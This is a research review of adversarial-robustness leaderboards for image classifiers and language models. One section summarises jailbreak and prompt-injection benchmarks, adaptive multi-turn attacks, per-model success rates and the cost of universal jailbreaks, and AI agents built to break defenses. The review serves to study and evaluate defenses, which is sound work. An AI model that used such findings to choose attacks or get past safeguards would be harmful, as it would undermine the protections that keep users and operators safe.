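Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two search for harmful pixel changes without using the model's gradients, and the third tries many rotations and shifts. The team expected some defenses to beat these attacks without being robust, and built one as a demonstration. It adds random noise to each picture and outputs only 0 or 1 instead of graded scores. One pixel attack moves along the boundary between the two classes, which the noise keeps shifting. The other estimates a gradient from small changes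 in the scores, which the 0-or-1 output hides. The defense therefore stops both pixel attacks by disrupting their searches, but it doesn't help against the third attack, which simply tries all its rotations and shifts.

In the main contest, defenders would have to follow these rules:

- The model answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". A single confident mistake on a valid picture breaks the defense.
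- The model must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, so it can't abstain on everything.
- It must withstand all adversarial pictures that attackers have submitted so far.
- The code must be public and readable, and the model must process at least one picture per minute on a specified graphics processor.

At least three human judges would examine each attack picture, and it would count only if all of them were certain of the answer. Drawings, toys and partly hidden objects would be invalid. A defender could appeal to a review board. The board would also select promising defenses every few weeks. The first of these to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers.

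In this contest, a defense could not win by disrupting a particular search method, because attackers could read the code and change their method. Attackers would probably break Brown and colleagues' example quickly, since they could average over the noise or remove the rounding of the scores before computing gradients.

A leaderboard that relies on human attackers needs prize money, judges' time and attackers who are interested in taking part. A defense that survives for 90 days may be robust, or attackers may have put as little effort into breaking it as they put into many of the defenses on RobustML. Prizes would help, but attackers would probably still concentrate on the defenses that looked easiest to break.

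Live attacks also make defenses hard to compare. Two broken defenses get the same result even if one lasted a day and the other 80 days. Ranking defenses by survival time would partly measure how many people attacked them. Later entries would also face more experienced attackers and a larger collection of pictures from earlier attacks, though pictures made to fool other models may be easy for a new one.

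The 2018 paper is only a proposal. Brown and colleagues hadn't decided how large the prizes would be and were still asking for comments on the rules. It is unclear whether the main contest ever took place or whether any defense won the prize.

### Scoring how fast a defense adapts

The other three designs test a finished model. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should also plan to update their models, since no single model seems likely to resist every future attack. They cite the best worst-case score on MultiRobustBench, 3.30, as a sign of how far current models are from such robustness.

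They call their proposed goal *continual adaptive robustness* (CAR). The defender's knowledge set grows over time, for example when researchers publish a new attack or the company's security team finds one. The defender may update the model each time, but must meet two limits on error. A later paper, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, writes them as follows:

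$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if a new attack appeared within the last } \Delta t,\\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h_t$ is the model in use at time $t$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its union error over all attacks known by then. The limit $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ is looser because the defender has had no time to prepare. After a grace period $\Delta t$, the stricter limit $\delta_{\text{known}}$ applies to the new attack and all earlier ones. Dai and colleagues also require low error on clean pictures at all times.

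They describe a harder version of the problem, *adversarial resilience*, in which the defender sees only the attacked pictures that reach the deployed model. These pictures come without correct labels or clean originals, and an attacker could submit misleading ones to spoil the update. CAR avoids these difficulties because the defender knows how the new attack works and can run it on ordinary training pictures.

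The 2025 paper tests a method for CAR on CIFAR-10, with a large residual network and four attack types that arrive in the order $\ell_2$, StAdv, $\ell_\infty$, ReColor. It works as follows:

1. **Initial training.** The developers train the network on $\ell_2$ noise for 100 epochs. A penalty discourages large differences between its outputs for a clean picture and for the attacked version whose outputs are farthest away.
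2. **Arrival.** StAdv appears, and the deployed network faces it unprepared.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The developers train for ten more epochs with the same penalty. For each batch of pictures they choose one known attack at random, with a higher chance for attacks that currently cause more errors.
4. **Retention.** They test the updated network on the old attacks as well as the new one, then wait for the next attack.

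The penalty, called *adversarial $\ell_2$ regularization* (ALR), averages this largest difference over the $n$ training pictures:

$$R(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\|h(x_i)-h(x')\|_2.$$

The symbols are the same as in the formula for variation regularization, which compares two attacked versions instead. The results with ALR were:

| Stage | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | Union of known attacks | Training hours |
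|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on $\ell_2$ | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 69.84% | 17.17 |
| Update for StAdv | 59.18% | 65.14% | 15.36% | 63.31% | 55.83% | 3.47 |
| Update for $\ell_\infty$ | 67.99% | 61.55% | 36.59% | 72.16% | 35.68% | 2.87 |
| Update for ReColor | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% | 3.35 |

The penalty mattered most before the first update. A network trained on $\ell_2$ noise labeled 48.23% of StAdv-warped pictures correctly with the penalty and 2.08% without it. The penalty also reduced forgetting. When the developers fine-tuned on StAdv alone, accuracy under $\ell_2$ noise fell by 7.62 points with the penalty and 24.25 points without it.

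The table also shows that the update for StAdv cut accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise from 34.00% to 15.36%, which made the network more vulnerable to the next attack in the sequence. A score based only on known attacks would miss this drawback. Suppose a leaderboard sets $\delta_{\text{known}}$ at 70% and $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ at 80%. When $\ell_\infty$ noise arrives, the union error is about 84.7%, so the defender fails the 80% limit for unknown attacks. The next update lowers the error to 64.3% in less than three hours of training, which meets the 70% limit for known attacks but doesn't undo the earlier failure.

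The advantage over simpler methods is mixed. The paper compares its final network with networks trained from scratch on all four attacks:

| Method | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Total training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with ALR | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |
| "Max" strategy from scratch | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| "Avg" strategy from scratch | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| Random choice of attack from scratch | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |

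Updating gives the best average accuracy, but the "max" strategy gives the best union accuracy. Training from scratch with randomly chosen attacks takes half as long in total. However, a developer who retrains this way may need about 13 hours after each new attack, whereas updating takes only about three. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results.

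In another of the paper's comparisons, the developers updated a network without the ALR penalty, using whichever known attack gave the highest loss on each picture. After all four attacks, its union accuracy was 36.02%, slightly above the ALR network's 34.92%, and its total training time was almost the same, at 26.75 hours. But its last update took 8.45 hours, compared with 3.35 for the ALR network, and it had almost no protection against StAdv when that attack first arrived. Both differences count under CAR but not in a test of the final model alone.

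A leaderboard for adaptation would prevent developers from relying on a lucky match between their training attacks and the test. Entrants would have to submit their training procedure, not just a finished model, so that the organizers could run it. If speed counted, the organizers would need to use identical hardware for all entrants.

Dai and colleagues suggest testing accuracy before and after each attack in a fixed sequence, but warn that a single order may favor some methods. Four attacks can be ordered in 24 ways, and the 2025 paper tests two. At 26.86 hours per sequence, testing all 24 would take up to about 640 hours for one entry. A fixed public sequence would also let developers prepare for later attacks during initial training. Drawing the order at random and keeping some attacks secret would make such preparation harder, though old and new entries are comparable only if they face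 the same sequences.

### How language-model leaderboards combine attacks

Developers of language-model tests face many of the same choices. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are two early tests, both from 2024. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes HarmBench as a test of 18 attack methods on 33 models, and JailbreakBench as a set of 100 harmful behaviors with a growing public collection of attack prompts. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page gives results for five attack methods and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well. The lab keeps different judges' decisions separate. This matters because a language model's answer has no fixed label like "frog", so a judge has to decide whether it is harmful, and a stricter judge gives different scores.

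Later tests differ in who can see the attacks and how they break down the results:

| Test | Attacks | Who or what judges success | Breakdown of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Public prompts | Several judges, with decisions kept separate | By attack method |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Public techniques, unpublished prompts | The evaluator from its ordinary safety benchmark | By type of harm |
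| AI Security Leaderboard | Mostly adapted from public sources | An evaluator checked against human labels | By type of harm, and by random or expert search |

MLCommons scores each system by its *resilience gap*, the difference between its ordinary safety result and its result under jailbreaks. This has the same weakness as the stability constant, since a system that is unsafe even without an attack can't get much worse, so its gap can be small. MLCommons therefore needs to report the safety results too, which it does. In version 0.5, it tested 39 systems. None did better under jailbreaks than without them, and none got a security grade above "Good". MLCommons didn't name the systems, so readers can't use the results to choose between products. In June 2026, it still described the benchmark as a draft.

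Timm and colleagues combine techniques within a single attack, as CARBEN does with changes to images. Their 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. They tested four language models on 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together, and counted a jailbreak as *universal* if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of harm:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-guided jailbreaks |
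|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance greatly raised the success rates but didn't change the order of the models, and it exposed mostly the same weaknesses as the random search. For Grok and Gemini, the rank correlation between the two searches was 0.93 across ten pairs of model and harm area. Random search alone may therefore be enough to rank models, even though it underestimates the danger from a skilled attacker. This evidence covers only four models, and the experts didn't adapt their attacks to each one.

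The two zeros don't distinguish between the best models, and they are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Even if the random jailbreaks were a fair sample, zero successes in 1,000 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. FAR.AI's cost estimates express this uncertainty better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs less than $300 for Grok and Gemini, and at least $14,000 for the other two.

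### Attackers that learn from failed attempts

Version 1.0 of FAR.AI's standard excludes attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues leave for later versions. Adjusting can make attacks succeed much more often. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses language models to attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacking model reads the agent's responses and changes its approach over up to 15 rounds. Success rates were 0% to 1% counting only the first round, and rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds.

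An average over scenarios can hide large differences here too. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results, but when the task was to protect a secret, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts against Opus and 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4. They succeeded in 3 of 60 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was far more vulnerable to false claims of authority.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* supports the same conclusion, although Cisco sells security products. It compares attacks using single messages with attacks over longer conversations on 15 models. For eight of them, the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time with single messages and 73.35% in conversations, while the rate for Nova Lite was 34.74 points lower in conversations. HarmBench and the MLCommons benchmark use only single messages, so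 their results may poorly predict robustness in conversations.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%, so the successes seem to cluster in a few vulnerable cases. A leaderboard therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly, because their success rate can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate.

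Live human attacks have continued alongside these automated tests. In 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition to attack AI agents. Participants in such a competition find attacks that the organizers wouldn't have thought of, but they can put more effort into some targets than others, as in the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed.

Automated attackers make it easier to test every entry with the same amount of effort. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defenses for AI agents that browse websites. The attacker gets up to ten rounds to refine its attack on each defense and can't reuse anything it learned from earlier ones, so the order of testing gives no defense an advantage. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker would reuse whatever had worked before.

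### Could AI agents attack every entry?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can read a defense's code and design an attack against it, which would make adaptive evaluation much less work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image-classifier defenses from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, which are much easier to read. The agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to alter the pictures without changing any pixel by more than a set limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

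In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report these success rates:

| Attacker | Course defenses | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The results on course code would have been a bad guide to progress, because Opus 4 was only slightly better than Sonnet 3.5 on that code but broke more than twice as many of the real defenses.

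An earlier version of the paper shows where agents failed. The strongest agent on real code at the time, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a suitable form and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked against 13, and a full attack broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, often because the agents called functions that version didn't have.

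These failures matter less for a leaderboard, because its rules require a model that runs in a standard form and has nonzero gradients. The Sonnet 3.7 agent broke half of the defenses once it had gradients. Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, since some of the defenses may be robust. RobustBench's leading network would count as unbroken by this standard, because it keeps more than three quarters of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

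Agents have probably improved since then, but it is unclear by how much on this task. In March 2026, the developers' results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The best recent evidence is from *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents developed algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, including against a model trained to resist such attacks. The paper argues that every new defense should be tested with automated attacks of this kind. Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. Agents may therefore become good at adapting known attacks to new defenses before they become good at inventing new types.

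Cost isn't a serious obstacle. In the earlier version, Carlini and colleagues paid between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At the higher price, attacking each of MultiRobustBench's 16 original models with all nine attack types would cost about $540, plus the computing time for the attacks. The organizers could afford to repeat this whenever a better agent appeared, and they would have to, because a model that survived a 2025 agent isn't comparable with one that survived a 2026 agent. Running several agents would also help, since *Adaptive Adversaries* found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best one alone.

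The organizers can easily verify an agent's success by checking that the altered pictures stay within the limit and that the model misclassifies them. They don't have to trust the agent or understand its method. For pixel noise, they can measure the change directly. For StAdv or ReColor, the agent would also have to submit the displacements or the color rule, so that the organizers could recreate the picture. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the agent may have missed a weakness that a human expert would find.

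## Do multi-attack leaderboards reward general defenses?

Stronger attacks would make a leaderboard's scores more accurate, but the scores push research in a useful direction only if raising them requires a more general defense. The argument that multi-attack leaderboards have this effect rests on four premises:

1. The scored attacks stand in for the attacks that matter, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
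2. A defense can climb the ranking only by becoming more general.
3. Entrants can't fit their defenses to the list of attacks.
4. Researchers build defenses with the leaderboard in mind.

If all four are true, the leaderboard moves research toward general defenses. The first three concern what a score measures, and the fourth concerns how researchers respond to it. Researchers might ignore a leaderboard that measures generality well, or many might enter one that measures the wrong thing.

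### Do the scored attacks stand in for the others?

The best argument for the first premise is that new attacks usually resemble old ones. Someone who wants to alter a picture without people noticing has to change its pixel values, positions or colors, and MultiRobustBench includes attacks of each kind. Its LPIPS attacks allow any change within a limit on visual distance. Resisting all nine of the benchmark's attack types would therefore be some evidence that a model can resist a new one.

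The list of attacks omits some types, such as patches and combined changes, and more than half of the average score comes from forms of bounded noise. Organizers could fix both problems by adding attacks and changing the weights. That would not settle the more basic question of whether resistance to familiar changes predicts resistance to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested this in a different field, network intrusion detection. An intrusion detector labels each connection on a computer network as harmless or as an attack, using numbers such as the connection's duration and the sizes of its packets. Zaro gave the same four kinds of detector two tests:

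- **Small changes to known attacks.** The attacker starts from an attack of a familiar family and alters it to avoid detection. Only 42 of the 82 numbers may change, because an attacker controls what its own computer sends but not how the victim answers. The limit lets a typical number roughly double. The result is the lowest detection rate under any of several search methods.
- **Unseen attack families.** Zaro removes one family from the training data, such as port scans or password guessing, retrains the detector on the other five and measures how often it detects the missing family. He repeats this for all six families and averages the results.

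In both tests, the detectors may raise a false alarm on about 1% of harmless connections. The detection rates on two collections of network traffic were:

| Detector | 2017 data, small changes | 2017 data, unseen families | 2018 data, small changes | 2018 data, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 96.3% | 28.5% |
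| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | Not run | Not run |

On the 2017 data, random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, were equally robust to small changes, but one detected nearly twice as many attacks from unseen families. Comparing them only on robustness to small changes would not have revealed this difference.

Weak attacks don't explain the gap, at least for the two tree-based detectors. Zaro also solved the search exactly for a sample of connections and proved that at least 99.8% of them couldn't be hidden by any allowed change. He originally planned to use slightly altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and included the unseen families only to check that the substitute worked.

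On the 2017 data, every detector caught nearly all floods of traffic sent from many computers at once, even when training included no such floods, probably because it still included similar floods from a single source. This similarity didn't always help enough, since the convolutional network caught only 40.6% of the many-computer floods on the 2018 data. For some other attack families, the outcome depended on chance. On the 2017 data, the transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one training run and none in the other four.

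The single-author study covers four ordinary detectors and tests no defenses, so adversarial training might narrow or widen the gap. The gap may also be smaller for images, for two reasons. First, a warped image of a frog still belongs to a class the classifier was trained on with thousands of examples, whereas an intrusion detector has to recognize a kind of attack that was absent from its training data. Second, the detectors resisted small changes without any special training, while an undefended image classifier fails completely under pixel noise. Making an image classifier robust therefore changes it a great deal, and some of that change may help against other attacks.

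Results on images support a weaker version of Zaro's conclusion. For CIFAR-10 models trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise, Li and colleagues found that each additional point of accuracy under the training attack was associated with 0.66 more points under unfamiliar pixel-norm attacks, but only 0.37 more under StAdv, ReColor and LPIPS attacks. Accuracy under the training attack also predicts accuracy under StAdv poorly, so robustness to noise seems to carry over fairly well to other noise but unreliably to warps.

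A multi-attack leaderboard avoids the simplest version of this mistake because it tests warps directly. But predicting robustness to a tenth attack type from results on nine relies on the same kind of inference. Someone could partly check that inference with the existing results by computing, for each attack type, every entry's average over the other eight and seeing how well it predicts the entry's score on that type. Dai and colleagues don't report this calculation. The prediction would probably work for the noise types, which resemble one another, and fail for the warps, since the best models on elastic and StAdv attacks rank only seventh and sixth overall.

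### Can a defense climb without becoming more general?

Ranking by average score keeps models that resist only one attack type from reaching the top. A model that matched the reference networks on clean pictures and on one attack type but failed completely on the other eight would score 21/181, or 11.6%. The top entries score more than five times as much, so they must resist several types.

Yet a developer can also climb by getting better at what the model already does well. To separate this from a gain in generality, Li and colleagues use a measure called *effective robustness*:

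$$R'(f)=R_{\text{unfamiliar}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{training}}(f)\big).$$

Here $R_{\text{training}}(f)$ is model $f$'s accuracy under its training attack, and $\beta$ is the same kind of fitted line as the one behind the predicted ceilings. A positive value means that the model lies above the line. Common improvements to a model affect the two quantities differently:

| Change to the model | Accuracy under unfamiliar attacks | Effective robustness |
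|---|---|---|
| Extra training pictures | Higher | Higher |
| Larger network | Higher | Lower |
| Variation regularization | Higher | Higher |
| MMA training | Higher | Higher, reaching 10.74 points |
| Hypersphere embedding | Higher | Higher, reaching 16.22 points |

MMA trains a network to increase the distance between each picture and the nearest altered version that it misclassifies. A larger network usually becomes more robust overall, but it gains less against unfamiliar attacks than its accuracy under the training attack would predict. A ranking by average accuracy would still place the larger network higher.

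Someone who only wants a robust classifier may not care about the difference, since higher accuracy under every attack is useful however the developer obtained it. The incentive matters more for research. If extra data reliably adds a few points, fewer researchers will work on methods that might defend against warps. Extra data can even make such weaknesses worse, as it did for the LPIPS-trained networks whose average rose while their lowest ratios on StAdv and ReColor fell.

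The worst-case ranking should correct this, because strength against noise can't compensate for weakness against warps. At present, however, a large improvement can barely change the worst-case score. Suppose a model's lowest ratio is 2.8, under the strongest StAdv attack, and its second lowest is 3.0, under the strongest elastic attack. If a new method then raised all 20 StAdv ratios to 60, that would be a major advance, but the worst-case score would rise only from 2.8 to 3.0. If the StAdv ratios had averaged 30 before, the average score would rise by 3.3 points, showing the improvement more clearly even though averaging can hide weaknesses.

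Small gains in the worst-case score are also hard to interpret, because a useless constant classifier would beat every published entry.

A compromise would be to average the ratios within each attack type and rank models by their lowest type average. No original entry could score above 38.48, the best average ratio on elastic warps, but scores could spread over a range more than ten times as wide as the present one. The constant classifier would probably get no more than about 17, judging by the accuracy of Kang and colleagues' specialists on elastic warps. Steady progress on a model's weakest attack type would then raise its score steadily, but progress on the second-weakest type still wouldn't raise it until the weakest had improved.

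### A model trained on all nine attack types

The third premise has some practical support. Fitting a network to nine attack types at 20 strengths takes a lot of compute, and robustness to one type can conflict with robustness to another, as Tramèr and Boneh found with different kinds of noise. None of the 16 original entries tried it. But MultiRobustBench publishes its list of attacks and has no stated ban on training with them.

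A developer might train one large network on all nine attack types and score 95 in the average ranking and 60 in the worst-case ranking. Dai and colleagues would say this developer has full knowledge of the attacks. The average score would show that a single network can nearly match nine kinds of specialist at once. Neither score would be direct evidence about a tenth attack, since the network was trained on every scored attack.

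The network would still be an advance. Its worst-case score would be 18 times the current best, and anyone who expected these nine attacks would have good reason to use it. It would also be harder to build than it sounds, because training on an attack doesn't guarantee that the network learns to resist it. When Dai and colleagues added elastic warps to LPIPS training, the results barely changed. If the developer found a way to combine nine kinds of robustness in one network, the same method might also work for new attacks once researchers know about them.

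To test whether the network is general, the developer could use Zaro's method and retrain the network with part of the list left out. Suppose the full network averages a ratio of 80 on warps. If a version that never trained on warps still gets 75, its robustness doesn't depend on having seen them. If that version gets 15, the full network learned to resist those particular warps.

The developer should leave out elastic and StAdv attacks together, because training on one might help with the other. Similarly, training on one kind of traffic flood probably helped the intrusion detectors with another. The test would still be imperfect, since LPIPS attacks may produce some warped-looking pictures.

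The MultiRobustBench site already offers a simpler comparison. It can chart each model's "CR-in" and "CR-out", which are apparently its competitiveness ratios on attacks inside and outside its knowledge set. A ranking by CR-out couldn't include the network trained on every attack, because there would be no attacks outside its knowledge set.

Such a ranking might also change how the present leaders compare. The first entry in the average ranking has seen 16 of the 181 conditions and the second has seen 5. If both models had a ratio of 100 on the conditions they had seen, their averages over the rest would be

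$$\frac{181\times 67.76-16\times 100}{165}=64.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{181\times 65.44-5\times 100}{176}=64.5.$$

Under this assumption, the leader's advantage would shrink from 2.32 points to about 0.2. The true ratios may differ, but most of the advantage could come from training on more of the scored attacks.

### Choosing among many versions

A developer can also fit a model to the list without training on any of its attacks, by building many versions and keeping the one that scores best. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied a related problem in machine-learning contests, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions for the same test examples.

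They describe an attack on such a contest that requires no knowledge of the task. For questions with two possible answers, the entrant does the following:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, 400 random submissions would produce a final list that scores about 57% on the leaderboard but still about 50% on other questions. The error in the displayed score grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test examples.

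Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats that previous best, so the entrant learns little from small random differences. The error then grows only as a power of $\log k$.

Overfitting can be mild even without this protection. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on the website Kaggle with 1,830 submissions from 200 teams. The differences between scores on the public test examples and on a separate private set were no larger than chance would produce. This may be because entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their best score, which has much the same effect as the Ladder. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes a similar assumption, which it calls the "leaderboard principle", that a researcher cares only about whether a model improved on the previous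 best.

This reassuring result concerns test examples, and a multi-attack leaderboard also has a small sample of attack types. Suppose, generously, that the nine types were a random sample of all possible attacks. Hoeffding's inequality, which Blum and Hardt use for test examples, says that an average over $n$ random cases is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the true average with a probability of at least 95%. For 10,000 test pictures, this is 1.4 percentage points. For nine attack types, it is 45 points. The inequality covers the worst case, so typical errors are smaller, and it applies to a model chosen before the test. Picking the best of many versions would make the error larger.

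The Ladder wouldn't solve this problem. If a developer finds a setting that improves resistance to the listed warps but reduces resistance to others, the gain on the leaderboard is real and may be far too large to be due to chance. More test pictures would only confirm the gain, but testing on attacks that the developer didn't use to choose the setting would reveal the harm.

### Diverse attacks and stable rankings

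Leaderboards with few attack types could add more, but Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that more diverse benchmarks are less stable. They compare a benchmark to an election in which the models are candidates and each task is a voter that ranks them. They call a benchmark *ordinal* if it uses only each task's ranking of the models, and *cardinal* if it averages their numerical scores.

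Ordinal benchmarks can change their verdict about two models when a third one enters. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, which could just as well be nine attack types. Four types rank three defenses in the order E, F, G. Three types rank them F, G, E, and two rank them G, E, F. Counting how often each defense beats another gives 10 wins each for E and F and 7 for G. Then defense H enters. F beats it on all nine types, E on six and G on two. F now has 19 wins, E has 16 and G has 9, so F leads alone although nothing about E or F has changed. (The paper gives E 17 wins, but its own rankings add up to 16.)

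MultiRobustBench doesn't have this problem, because its score is cardinal. Each model's ratio depends on its own accuracy and on fixed reference networks, so a new entry doesn't change the other scores.

The ranking on a cardinal benchmark can also change when a task is altered without changing which model does better on it. For example, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that task closer together, so the task counts for less in the average. They call such changes *irrelevant* and measure how far they can alter the final ranking.

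They compare this sensitivity with a measure of diversity based on how much the tasks disagree. For $m$ models and $n$ tasks, it is

$$W=1-\frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3-m)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is found by adding up each model's ranks over all tasks, taking the difference from the average total, and summing the squares of these differences. If all nine attack types ranked E, F and G in the same order, the totals would be 9, 18 and 27 and $W$ would be 0. In the example above, the totals are 17, 17 and 20, which gives a $W$ of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

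Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, greater diversity was associated with greater sensitivity. No benchmark achieved a better trade-off between the two than a simple mixture of two useless extremes, one where every task gives the same ranking and one where the rankings are random.

None of the 18 benchmarks ranks image classifiers under attack, but the competitiveness ratio allows a closely related change. Replacing the reference networks with stronger ones leaves the order of the models on each attack the same, yet it can reverse their averages. For the two defenses used earlier to illustrate the ratio, suppose larger specialists raise the reference accuracy under noise from 50% to 70%, while the reference under warps stays at 40%:

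| Reference under noise | Defense A: noise, warps, average | Defense B: noise, warps, average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110, 5, **57.5** | 50, 50, **50** |
| 70% | 78.6, 5, **41.8** | 35.7, 50, **42.9** |

Defense B now leads, although neither defense's robustness has changed. An increase of this size is plausible because the best networks on RobustBench are far more accurate under noise than small ones.

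Dai and colleagues tried combining the accuracies before dividing, which leaves the order of models on each attack the same. This in effect tested whether an irrelevant change alters the overall rankings. The top three models kept their order in the average ranking but not in the worst-case ranking. The average ranking therefore passed the only available test, though only for three models.

Its stability may come partly from the five similar noise types, which probably tend to favor the same models. If so, replacing some of them with more varied attacks would make the list more representative but the ranking less stable. That would be a reasonable trade, because a stable ranking is of little use if it mostly measures one ability. Organizers could then publish results for each attack type alongside the overall rank and treat small differences in rank as ties. Anyone with those results could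 measure the trade-off between variety and stability using *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Zhang and Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

### Do researchers build for these leaderboards?

RobustBench shows that researchers will use a robustness leaderboard. Developers have added dozens of models to its main table since 2021, and other researchers have reused its models. Dai and colleagues took two of their entries from its collection, and Li and colleagues gathered 187 models from RobustBench and other published work.

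Even this is limited evidence that a leaderboard changes what researchers build. Many were working on $\ell_\infty$ noise before RobustBench appeared in 2020, and its organizers chose threat models that were already popular. The leaderboard may have strengthened this focus or only recorded it.

There is less evidence for MultiRobustBench. The 2025 comparison by Wang, Wei and colleagues with four leaderboard entries is a direct sign of use, but it relies on the average ratio, which a developer can raise without making a model robust to warps. Li and colleagues cite the benchmark and suggest that MMA and hypersphere embedding could help against multiple attacks, but they score models by average accuracy. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, which shares researchers with MultiRobustBench, reports its main results as average and union accuracy. Some researchers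 use the ratio and others prefer simpler scores, but these papers are too few to show how common either choice is.

A full MultiRobustBench evaluation requires a lot of computation, which gives developers a reason to prefer a simpler test. A developer who wants to report robustness to warps in a paper can run StAdv once and give the accuracy.

The 2023 rankings can't show an incentive effect because every model in them is older than the leaderboard. The methods for training on several norms date from 2019 and 2020, perceptual training from 2020, and variation regularization from 2022. Their developers were already trying to resist several attacks or unfamiliar ones. MMA and hypersphere embedding are also from 2020, and Li and colleagues discovered their strong results against unfamiliar attacks by testing them three years later. Broad testing therefore succeeded in finding general methods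 without anyone competing for a rank.

Defenses developed after 2023 would provide better evidence. If the leaderboard changed research, more new defenses should report results on warps and color changes than the earlier trend would predict, and their developers should cite these results as a reason for design choices. Submissions alone would be weaker evidence, since a developer can enter a model built for another purpose.

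The third and fourth premises are also in tension. While few researchers build defenses for MultiRobustBench, its scores are fairly unlikely to come from defenses fitted to its attacks, but they have little influence. If many compete on it, its influence will grow, but more developers will train on the listed attacks or use the scores to choose among versions of their defenses. The organizers would then need new or hidden attacks to tell general defenses from those fitted to the benchmark.
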